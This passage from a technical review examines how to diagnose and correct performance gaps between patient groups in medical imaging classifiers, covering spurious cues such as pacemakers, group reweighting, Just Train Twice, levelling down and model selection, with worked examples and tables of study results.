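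Presentation disparities are harder to correct. Breast cancer looks different in men and women partly because breast density differs, so a model should learn both appearances. For this, Jones and colleagues suggest standard training, possibly with the patient's sex as an extra input. But if doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors in another, their patients' scans will show more advanced disease. Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy for this kind of disparity except collecting better data. Resampling by region would repeat the late scans without adding early ones.

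Weighting groups cannot correct wrong labels either. If software has labelled 50 of 200 ill women as healthy, counting every woman's image twice also counts those 50 errors twice. Group DRO could give these errors even more weight, because a model that correctly recognises the disease in those women has a high loss on their images. The test labels may contain the same errors, in which case an audit would count the model's correct diagnoses as mistakes. Jones and colleagues recommend relabelling the data using one consistent policy.

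Separate heads for men and women would probably increase the damage, because the women's head would learn only from the women's labels. In the mislabelling experiment by Jones and Glocker described earlier, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy where the model could easily identify it. In one X-ray dataset, the correctly labelled sex also did significantly worse. Jones and Glocker attribute this to the model learning a separate rule for each sex, which left fewer examples for each rule.

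If a disease is harder to see in one group, as when a beard hides part of a face, changing the training groups will not supply the missing information. Differences in how easy a disease is to detect can also hide a bias. Ferrante and Echeveste point out that people with poor access to healthcare tend to seek help later, when their disease is more advanced and easier to detect. A model could then seem as accurate for them as for everyone else while doing worse at each stage of the disease. Comparing patients at the same stage would reveal this.

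Some gaps between groups come from the way performance is measured. Researchers often score a model that outlines organs with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the sum of the two areas. Suppose a model misses 100 pixels of a child's heart that covers 1,000 pixels, and 100 pixels of an adult's heart that covers 4,000. The score is 0.95 for the child and 0.99 for the adult. Ferrante and Echeveste warn that such a difference may come from organ size rather than bias in the model, and suggest adjusting the measure for size.

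### When a group's share of the training data matters

The standard reason for balancing data by sex is that one sex is scarce, but scarcity does not always cause a performance gap. Larrazabal and colleagues found that models did worse for whichever sex was scarce, while Weng and colleagues often found no such effect. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) investigated why the effect varies in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*

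They trained a model on a random part of a dataset, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on 11 equally sized versions of the remaining data. One group's share rose from 0% to 100% across the versions, in steps of 10 percentage points. They did this for many attributes in four datasets of digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For each attribute, they fitted a straight line to a group's accuracy against its share of the fine-tuning data. A slope of 0.10 means that accuracy is 10 percentage points higher when all the fine-tuning data comes from that group than when none of it does.

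In the three realistic datasets, the slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning data included no images from that source.

The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Patients with support devices, such as pacemakers or tubes, accounted for less than a fifth of the X-rays in the first round of training, yet adding more of their X-rays did not reduce the model's loss on them. For some groups on which the original model did badly, performance barely improved as their share of the data rose. Groups in which one label was much more common than the other did not consistently benefit either.

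Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters when the model represents that group differently from the rest. They compared groups within each label, for example ill men with ill women and healthy men with healthy women, using the total variation distance described earlier, which ranges from 0 to 1. In a task of telling odd digits from even ones, the distance between digits above and below five was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits. A model fine-tuned only on digits below five did badly on those above five, but one fine-tuned only on red digits did about as well on green digits as on red ones.

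They also prove a bound. Take two classifiers that use the same fixed representation and were fine-tuned on data that differ only in the mix of groups. Suppose that, for each label, the distance between the groups' representations is at most ε on the test data. Then for either group *s*,

$$|\text{Acc}'_s-\text{Acc}''_s|\le 2\varepsilon+|\text{Acc}'-\text{Acc}''|$$

Here Acc′ and Acc″ are the two classifiers' overall accuracies, and the subscript marks accuracy within the group. If a classifier receives nearly the same representations for ill women as for ill patients in general, it must classify them nearly alike, so its accuracy for women stays within ε of its overall accuracy. The 2ε arises because this holds for both classifiers. With ε = 0.02 and overall accuracies that differ by one percentage point, changing the mix could change women's accuracy by at most five percentage points.

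The bound needs one more condition than the paper's main text gives. Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of an equally large group B are ill, and the images contain no useful information, so ε is zero. A classifier trained only on group A would call everyone ill, and one trained only on group B would call everyone healthy. Both are right half the time overall, so the bound allows no change in accuracy within a group, but replacing the first classifier with the second lowers accuracy for group A from 90% to 10%. The bound holds if illness is equally common in both groups, or if accuracy means balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on ill and healthy patients. The experiments used balanced accuracy, so this gap does not affect them.

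The theorem also guarantees only that balancing matters little when groups have similar representations. It does not show that balancing helps when they differ. The evidence for that is a correlation between distance and slope, which appeared in all three realistic datasets and persisted when the researchers retrained whole networks (correlations from 0.33 to 0.93). When they added a penalty in the first round of training that reduced the distance by about 13%, the slope fell as they predicted, from 0.01 to 0.00, though it had little room to fall.

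In two large models that other teams had each trained on over a million medical images, X-ray view and imaging procedure separated the representations more than age, ethnicity or gender did. Balancing the fine-tuning data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two or three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. But the gain was in accuracy across views and procedures, so balancing by view may not narrow a gap between racial groups. That would also depend on how unevenly the views are spread among those groups.

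Estimates of the distance are noisy and tend to be too high for small groups, one of which had only 60 images. Alloula and colleagues also worry that people could use their results as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups. A low slope means that changing a group's share of the data, with the total fixed, would not help, but the model may still work poorly for that group.

### When balancing leaves the model biased

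Balancing by cue and label removes the link between the two in the training data, but a model can still be biased afterwards, depending on how the data were generated. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show this in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, where they weighted each combination of cue and label as reweighing does.

Three of their experiments used handwritten digits, and the task was to tell low digits from high ones. The cue was red or blue noise across the top of each image. A fourth used the text of Amazon reviews, and the task was to predict whether readers had found a review helpful. The cue was a string of letters that the researchers had added to common words. The table gives accuracy on data like the training data and on unbiased data, where the cue does not predict the label.

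| Task and training data | Data like the training data | Unbiased data | Worst group, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, not balanced | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits with a second cue, balanced on the first | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits with noise colour set by cue and label, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Reviews, balanced by label only | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
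| Reviews, balanced by cue and label | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |

Balancing worked well in the simplest case, which resembles the pacemaker example. It worked less well when the images also contained a green cross whose position was linked to the label. The researchers had balanced only the colour, so the model could still use the cross. A hospital that balanced its X-rays by pacemaker and diagnosis but overlooked chest drains would have the same problem.

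The 0% has a different cause. In that experiment, the noise had one colour if the digit was low and the attribute had its first value, and the other colour in every other case. The first colour therefore appeared only on low digits, and weighting the images could not change that. In the unbiased data, colour depended on the attribute alone, so some high digits had the first colour too. The training data contained no such images, and the model apparently classified all of them as low. If accuracy on the other three combinations was about 90%, overall accuracy would be about 67.5%, very close to the figure in the table.

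Schrouff and colleagues call such features entangled. In medicine, a presentation disparity can create them, because the appearance of the disease depends on both the illness and the group. Balancing the data by group and diagnosis does not change that appearance. According to their analysis, a penalty that makes predictions independent of the attribute among examples with the same label can succeed where balancing fails, but it cannot deal with a second cue that the developers have left out.

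With the reviews, balancing made the model fairer but somewhat less accurate. Here the text influences the label, whereas in an X-ray the disease influences the image. Weights that depend on the label therefore also distort the relationship between what a review says and how helpful readers find it. Schrouff and colleagues recommend a penalty without balancing for such tasks. However, their comparison of 57.4% with 65.8% overstates the loss of accuracy, because the higher figure comes from data in which the added letters still helped. On unbiased data, the balanced model was more accurate.

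### When correcting one cue brings out another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured what happens when developers correct for only one of two cues. They built a dataset, UrbanCars, by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the images.

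The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost when a cue was misleading, compared with its accuracy on data like the training data. A negative number is a gain.

| Cue labels used | Method | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | DomainInd | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
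| Object | Group DRO | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | DomainInd | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Both | Group DRO | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Both | DomainInd | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

Correcting with background labels more than doubled the accuracy lost on images with a misleading object, and correcting with object labels did the same for images with a misleading background. With labels for both cues, each method reduced the accuracy lost when the object, the background or both were misleading, but accuracy on data like the training data fell from 97.6% to 91.6% with group DRO and to 89.0% with DomainInd.

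Correcting one cue still helped on images where both were misleading. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this pattern with a simple linear model that adds up the weights of the features supporting each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. Suppose the lungs in an X-ray have a weight of 3, a pacemaker 2 and a chest drain 4. If only the drain is misleading, the right answer leads by 5 to 4. Once developers remove the pacemaker's influence, the wrong answer leads by 4 to 3. If both cues are misleading, the wrong answer leads by 6 to 3 before the correction and by 4 to 3 after it, so the model is still wrong, but by less. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst combination of cues never falls as developers correct more of them, although accuracy on other combinations can fall.

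That guarantee does not cover a gap between men and women. Suppose each cue is misleading for 5% of men and 20% of women, independently of the other. Before the correction, the model is wrong only when both cues are misleading, which happens for 0.25% of men and 4% of women. After the developers remove the influence of pacemakers, the model is wrong whenever the drain is misleading, which happens for 5% of men and 20% of women. The gap between the sexes grows from 3.75 percentage points to 15, even though the pacemaker was unevenly spread and looked like a sensible target. Removing the influence of drains as well would close the gap.

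Alavi found the same pattern in neural networks, using edited images instead of training groups to correct the cues. In one test, photographs of birds had both a background and a watermark as cues:

| Cues corrected | Only the watermark misleading | Only the background misleading | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | | 93.4% |
| Watermark | | 86.2% | 85.8% |
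| Both | | | 98.2% |

The side effects here were small compared with the improvement for the worst group. They were much larger in a test with eight artificial cues, where correcting four cues lowered accuracy by 42 points on images in which only some of the other four were misleading. Developers who correct a cue should therefore repeat the whole audit, including for groups that had no gap before.

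### Effects on other protected attributes

Correcting for sex can also change a gap between racial groups. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, measured such effects on tables of personal records about income, credit, reoffending and medical care. The protected attributes in each dataset were sex and either race or age. The researchers corrected for one attribute and measured the gaps for both, using six kinds of model.

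The table gives the average relative change in two gaps between groups. The first is the difference in how often each group gets a favourable prediction. The second is the same difference, counting only people who should get one.

| Method | Favourable predictions, corrected attribute | Favourable predictions, other attribute | Correct favourable predictions, corrected attribute | Correct favourable predictions, other attribute |
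|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | +3.6% | +97.2% | −29.3% | +49.6% |
| FairGenerate | −10.6% | +110.5% | −43.4% | +37.5% |
| LTDD | −29.2% | −1.5% | −3.1% | −0.9% |
| FairMask | −24.4% | −0.8% | −41.3% | +2.6% |
| MirrorFair | −50.9% | −1.5% | −42.0% | −3.9% |
| Correlation tuning | −46.9% | −0.4% | −51.0% | +0.1% |

Fair-SMOTE and FairGenerate roughly doubled the first gap for the attribute they did not correct for. Both add synthetic records to the training data, and Xiao and colleagues argue that this changes the links between all the features and the label. Their own method, correlation tuning, changes only the recorded attribute. To correct for sex on the income data, for example, it relabels some high-earning men as women until sex and income are no longer linked, or until a search finds the best compromise between fairness and accuracy. This does not change the link between race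 and income.

These are averages over 60 combinations of dataset, attribute and model, so a change near zero could hide increases in some cases and decreases in others. The percentage changes can also be large when the gaps are small. In the income data, for example, one standard model's rates of favourable predictions differed by 9 percentage points between racial groups. In some of the medical data the difference was only 3 or 4 points, so doubling it would matter less. All the methods corrected for protected attributes, so the experiment does not show whether correcting for a cue such as a pacemaker would have smaller side effects.

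### Levelling down

A method can narrow a gap without helping anyone. Ferrante and Echeveste illustrate this with a model that replaces some of its predictions with coin tosses. In the invented X-ray results, the model is right for 89% of men and 78% of women. If coin tosses replace half the diagnoses, accuracy falls to 69.5% for men and 64% for women, and the gap halves from 11 points to 5.5. If they replace all the diagnoses, the gap is zero.

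In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) found that many published methods have a similar effect on image classifiers. On CelebA, they added a penalty for differences between men and women in the share of positive cases the model detected. As they strengthened the penalty, the difference shrank, but accuracy fell in every group, including the worst-off. The better-off group lost most, whereas in ordinary levelling down it is the only group that loses.

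Their explanation starts from three sources of error in a group: noise *N*, where people disagree about the right label; bias *B*, the errors that a method makes whichever sample of training data it gets; and variance *V*, the extra errors that depend on the sample. The expected gap between groups A and B is then

$$|(N_A+B_A+V_A)-(N_B+B_B+V_B)|$$

A simple model of loan applicants makes many errors even on its training data, mostly from noise and bias, so developers can balance those errors between groups and expect the balance to carry over to new applicants. A large image network can fit its training data perfectly, which leaves no training errors to balance. The gap in errors between groups on new images then comes almost entirely from the difference in variance, and a penalty calculated on the training images provides no useful information about that difference. The penalty can still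 narrow the gap by disturbing training enough to make the model worse for everyone.

This argument applies better to scarcity than to a misleading cue. If every sample of training data contains the same link between pacemakers and illness, networks trained on different samples will make the same errors on images that conflict with that link. Those errors are bias, even though each network fits its training data perfectly. Reweighting the data can reduce them. Grouping by cue and label raised accuracy for the worst-off group in the experiments on training groups described earlier.

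Zietlow and colleagues recommend more varied training data for the worst-performing group when gaps come from variance. They generated synthetic faces and used held-out images to decide which groups needed them, which improved accuracy for the most disadvantaged groups on CelebA. The protected attribute is useful here because developers can use it to decide where to add data.

Levelling down is easy to miss if developers report only the gap and average accuracy, because a fall in average accuracy looks like an expected effect of making a model fairer. Zietlow and colleagues recommend reporting the accuracy of the worst-off group, and Ferrante and Echeveste would also report the results for every other group. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that it would be grossly inappropriate in medical testing to achieve equality by diagnosing fewer patients correctly in every group.

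Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when a method removes information that is still useful. Jones and Glocker prove this for methods like CFair that aim to remove the protected attribute from a model's representation. They call such a method effective if it removes information that standard training would have kept, and harmless if the representation still contains everything in the image that helps predict the label on the test data. Their proof assumes that data are unlimited and that standard training keeps only information that helps predict the label. If the test data have the same distribution as the training data, information that helps predict the label in training also does so in testing, so no such method can be both effective and harmless. The same reasoning applies to a cue such as a pacemaker if it still predicts the disease where the hospital uses the model.

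## How can the right training groups be found?

To group X-rays by pacemaker and diagnosis, developers need to know that pacemakers are the problem and to have a pacemaker label for every training image. They usually have neither. Even in CheXpert, only about 2% of the images had pacemaker labels.

Developers can test a cue they already suspect or search the model's errors for one. They can also use a model's mistakes to decide which examples to weight more heavily, without identifying a cue.

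### Testing a suspected cue

Developers may suspect that a model relies on a particular cue because of a clinician's comment, an earlier study or a column in the data. To test this, they label the cue in their test images and check whether the performance gap between men and women closes when the cue is equally common in both groups, as Olesen and colleagues did with chest drains. The training images need no new labels at this stage.

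The main difficulty is that conflicting images are rare. If the pacemaker cue is right for 95% of 1,000 men, only 50 of their images conflict with it. If a model classifies 55% of those 50 correctly, the margin of error is about 14 points. In a test set where half the images conflict, this alone makes the model's accuracy on men uncertain by 7 points, which is more than the 6-point gap in the earlier pacemaker example. With 400 conflicting images of men, the uncertainty would fall to about 2.5 points.

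### Searching for an unknown cue

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied slice discovery, the approach Olesen and colleagues used, to a model that detects an enlarged heart. They clustered images by the model's predictions and by features from CLIP, a general model of images and text. Their version does not use the true diagnoses, so a hospital could run it on new patients.

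The search produced 15 clusters, with accuracy ranging from 61% to 92%. Across groups defined by recorded attributes, accuracy ranged from 80% to about 95%, and men and women differed by only one point. The wider range across clusters exaggerates their advantage as a guide to the model's failures. In the worst cluster, the model flagged 98% of both ill and healthy patients as ill. A method that clusters by predictions will tend to group such images even if they share no visible feature.

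The cluster with the second-lowest accuracy was more informative. Many of its images showed pacemakers, and a similar cluster appeared when the researchers replaced CLIP with a medical version. They then retrained the model using group DRO, with membership of this cluster as the only group label. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so a change of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers also did not measure separately how the retraining affected men and women.

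Clusters still leave people to work out what the images have in common. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, gave part of that work to a language model:

1. Take all the images of one class, such as pneumothorax, and calculate how the features of correctly classified images differ on average from those of misclassified ones.
2. Find the sentences in a collection of radiology reports that best match this difference.
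3. Ask the language model which attributes the sentences suggest the classifier relies on.
4. Sort the images by how well they match each attribute, and compare the classifier's accuracy with and without it.

For pneumothorax, the sentences mentioned chest tubes. The classifier correctly identified roughly 98% of pneumothorax patients with tubes and 31% of those without. Ghosh and colleagues then used the inferred attributes to build balanced datasets and retrained the classifier's last layer on each. Accuracy on pneumothorax patients without tubes rose from 60.3% to 76.2%, compared with 71.1% for group DRO. The 60.3% starting figure differs from the earlier 31%, possibly because the 31% depends on how the method itself sorted the images.

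This approach works best for cues that radiologists write about. For cues that people cannot see, Achara and colleagues compare the image regions that three models rely on: the audited model, one trained on data balanced by sex, and one trained to recognise sex. If the audited model relies on the same regions as the sex classifier, it may be using sex as a shortcut. A pacemaker reveals little about a patient's sex, so this comparison could miss a model's reliance on pacemakers.

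Automatic searches are also least reliable when the conflicting examples are very rare. Delzer and Bender (2026) tested a tool that clusters maps of the input regions a model uses, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The tool labelled groups poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal in size.

### Just Train Twice

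Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid naming the cue in the training data. Their method assumes that a briefly trained model learns the shortcut first, so that its mistakes are mostly examples where the shortcut fails:

1. Train a model the standard way, but stop after a limited number of steps.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong. Call this the error set *E*.
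3. Make a new training set that contains every example in *E* λ times and every other example once.
4. Train the final model on this set in the standard way.

The final model therefore minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))$$

Suppose the briefly trained model predicted the diagnosis from pacemakers alone. In the hospital's archive of 4,000 images, it would get exactly the 500 conflicting images wrong. With λ = 7, the new training set would contain 3,500 conflicting and 3,500 aligned images. Developers would get the same mix by resampling aligned and conflicting images equally, but they would first need to label which images show pacemakers.

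In practice, error sets mix examples from different groups. In the Waterbirds dataset, the error set included 87.5% of the training images of waterbirds on land, but these images made up only 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. Mislabelled images can also end up in the error set and get extra weight. The length of the initial training matters too, because a model that has memorised its training data makes no mistakes on it, which leaves the error set empty.

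Still, the method came fairly close to group DRO, which had group labels for all the training data:

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| Civil Comments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

### Choosing the final model

Liu and colleagues used group labels in their validation data to choose settings such as λ and the length of the initial training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. They acknowledge that developers must therefore know about the cue to label it in the validation data. Other methods share this problem. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many methods, including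 some that train without group labels, and uses group labels to select the final model for all of them.

To test how much the choice of validation groups matters, Alloula and colleagues ran Just Train Twice on their four datasets and selected the final model using different groups. The table gives AUROC on the unbiased test set.

| Validation groups | X-rays | Digits | Faces | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
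| Standard training | 0.740 | 0.792 | 0.943 | 0.805 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.786 |
| Audited attribute | 0.791 | 0.890 | 0.948 | 0.786 |
| Cue | 0.695 | 0.890 | 0.948 | 0.786 |
| Cue and label | 0.791 | 0.925 | 0.943 | 0.831 |
| Cue, label and audited attribute | 0.682 | 0.922 | 0.943 | 0.831 |

On X-rays and comments, Just Train Twice did no better than standard training when it had no validation groups, but it did better when it had groups based on cue and label. Results on digits improved a great deal even without groups, which Alloula and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the task. Results on faces barely changed.

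For X-rays, selecting by sex alone worked as well as selecting by pacemaker and diagnosis. The two rules gave the same mean and the same standard deviation, so they probably picked the same models. The earlier worked example shows how this can happen. One model there was right on 97% of aligned and 55% of conflicting images, and the retrained one on 90% and 85%. On validation data like the archive, the three selection rules would compare these figures:

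| Selection rule | Relies on pacemakers | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy for the worse-off sex | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy on the worst combination of pacemaker and diagnosis | 55% | 85% |

The model that relies on the shortcut has higher average accuracy, but the retrained model is more accurate for the worse-off sex, because women have more images that conflict with the shortcut. Developers can therefore use sex to choose a model even when balancing by sex does nothing in training. However, the margin for the worse-off sex is only 0.4 points, which a small validation set could easily reverse, whereas grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis separates the models by 30 points.

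Finer validation groups are not always better. Selecting by all three attributes gave the worst X-ray result in the table. The smallest of those eight groups has about 40 images in the whole dataset and far fewer in the validation data, so the accuracy measured on it is mostly noise.

Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 validation images, but 76.0% with half as many. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), on learning for many groups at once, recommends choosing by overall loss when validation data are scarce, because worst-group loss is then too variable. This is risky when a cue is involved, since overall loss can favour the shortcut. Delzer and Bender also found model selection unreliable when validation data contained few examples from the rare groups. A hospital with few such examples would probably gain more from finding and labelling extra conflicting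 images than from trying another training method.

### Labelling a known cue from a few examples

Once developers know the cue, they don't have to label every image by hand. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) extends a small set of expert labels to the remaining images. For medical devices in X-rays, an expert picks one set of examples with a device and one without, each with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients. A pretrained medical image model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers average these lists within each set. Every other image gets the label of the set whose average is closer to its own list. Because both sets contain the same mix of ill and healthy patients, the difference between the averages mainly reflects the device.

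They tested this on pneumothorax in CheXpert, with training data in which about 98% of the images in each class had the same predicted device label. A simple classifier reached 35.6% accuracy on its worst combination of disease and device. Weighting the training images by the inferred groups raised this to 71.0% and raised average accuracy from 63.9% to 80.0%. Just Train Twice reached 57.3%, but it used a network pretrained on everyday photographs, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. On skin images, where a ruler was the cue, the same weighting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 58.6% but lowered average accuracy from 98.2% to 74.8%.

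An inferred label can also be a probability. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, use a small labelled set to train a classifier to recognise the cue. If the classifier gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing water, 70% of the photograph's weight goes to the water group and 30% to the land group. With labels for 5% of the Waterbirds validation data, worst-group accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 76.0% for Just Train Twice.

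### How many wrong labels are too many?

In Alloula and colleagues' experiments, resampling and group DRO worked well until more than 10% of the labels assigning examples to cue-and-label groups were wrong, and still outperformed standard training when half were wrong. Methods that alter the model were less reliable. DomainInd worked well on X-rays despite wrong group labels, but on other datasets it often did worse than standard training at every error rate.

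A pacemaker detector that is 90% accurate would do more damage than one might expect from a 10% error rate. Alloula and colleagues replaced labels in proportion to how common each group was, so the rare groups stayed fairly pure. A detector, however, would mostly mislabel images from the common groups and put them in the rare ones. Of the 1,750 ill patients with pacemakers in the archive, it would place 175 in the group of ill patients without one, alongside 225 of the 250 who belong there. After resampling, 29% of the training images would conflict with the cue, compared with 50% if the labels were perfect. That is slightly worse than the 31% left when Alloula and colleagues replaced half the labels.

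Developers should therefore check how many images in the rarest groups really belong there, as well as the detector's overall accuracy. They should do this separately for each sex, because if the detector misses more pacemakers in women than in men, the correction will work less well for women.

### Do inferred groups narrow gaps between protected groups?

Most of these studies measured accuracy for combinations of cue and label. In *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also report the gaps between men and women and between younger and older people. Their task was to recognise features such as black hair in photographs of faces. They trained a standard model, measured its accuracy across attributes other than gender and age, and chose the attribute with the largest differences in accuracy. They then trained a network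 to separate the combinations of this attribute and the label in its representation. A second version added another attribute that was statistically independent of the first. For comparison, they used the same training method with gender.

| Accuracy gap between men and women, in points | Standard | Gender | One other attribute | Two other attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big nose | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
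| Black hair | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Stubble | 27.1 | 22.8 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Necktie | 18.0 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Sideburns | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Grey hair | 5.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Using one other attribute narrowed the gender gap in all six tasks, though never by as much as using gender did. Using two other attributes narrowed it more than gender did only for neckties and, slightly, for black hair. Randomly chosen attributes did worse than selected ones. So developers without gender labels can get much of the benefit, but these results give developers who have the labels little reason not to use them.

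Part of the improvement may come from a poor starting point. For neckties, sideburns and grey hair, the standard model and a rival method had identical accuracies to two decimal places, which suggests that both predicted "absent" for everyone. Majumdar and colleagues show that their standard model did this when predicting whether someone had a fringe. The selected attribute can also stand in for gender. For sideburns, the selected attribute's association with gender was 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

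Their selection rule would fail in the hospital's archive. The pacemaker cue is right for 87.5% of patients with a pacemaker and 87.5% of those without, so a model that relies on it would be equally accurate for both groups. To find the cue, the developers would have to compare the two groups' accuracy separately among ill and healthy patients.

### A procedure for the X-ray model

To combine these methods, the hospital's developers could start with the model that is right for 89% of men and 78% of women.

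1. Measure the gap and its uncertainty. With 1,000 patients of each sex, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. AUROC is also lower for women, so a new threshold would not be enough. If the AUROCs were similar, the developers should adjust the threshold first, as Lotfinia and colleagues suggest.

2. Check for causes other than a cue. The developers count the women in the training data, compare how common the disease is in each sex, and ask a radiologist to recheck a sample of labels for both.

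3. List candidate cues. These include recorded attributes such as hospital and X-ray view, devices that clinicians mention, and anything that distinguishes the best and worst clusters of images. Labelling a sample from each cluster is often enough to see a pattern, as it was with ECG cables.

4. Test each candidate. The developers compare accuracy for ill patients with and without a pacemaker, then do the same for healthy patients. Suppose the cue is right for 95% of men and 80% of women, and the model is right on 87% of aligned and 60% of conflicting images. The gap formula gives 0.15 × 0.27, or about 4 points, so pacemakers would explain roughly 4 of the 11 points and the search should continue. A test set with pacemakers balanced between the sexes provides a further check.

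5. Form the training groups. Pacemaker, diagnosis and sex together give eight groups, the best choice in Alloula and colleagues' experiments if the smallest groups are large enough. In the archive they have only 50 images each, so the developers should also try the four groups based on pacemaker and diagnosis. If they find two cues, they need to include both.

6. Retrain and compare. The developers train models with each grouping, with sex and diagnosis, with random groups as a control, and with no groups, and tune them all equally carefully. They choose between them on validation data by accuracy for the worse-off sex and for the worst combination of pacemaker and diagnosis.

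7. Audit men and women again, using new patients. The developers used the old test set to find the cue, so it can no longer give an impartial result. The new patients should resemble those the hospital will treat, and the audit should report accuracy and both error rates for each sex. It should also cover race, age and other devices, because correcting one cue can increase reliance on another. *CIFA* (2026), which tests such a cycle of auditing, correcting and auditing again on face analysis models, found no method that consistently removed all the disparities.

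### When to leave the model uncorrected

If no candidate explains a meaningful part of the gap and women are well represented in the training data, the developers have no good basis for choosing training groups. Alloula and colleagues' random groups generally made models worse, so trying a grouping just because its labels are available risks making the model worse. The developers should also stop if they have too few conflicting validation images to tell the candidate models apart, at least until they can collect more. They should keep the original model if the new audit shows that the gap narrowed only because accuracy fell for men.

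A model left uncorrected doesn't have to be used for every patient. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients from badly served groups to a specialist, even when nobody can explain the errors. One of their clusters contained many men with a high body mass index, and the model detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that cluster. For patients like these, a negative result is very weak evidence that the heart is a normal size, and a radiologist should read the X-ray without relying on the model.
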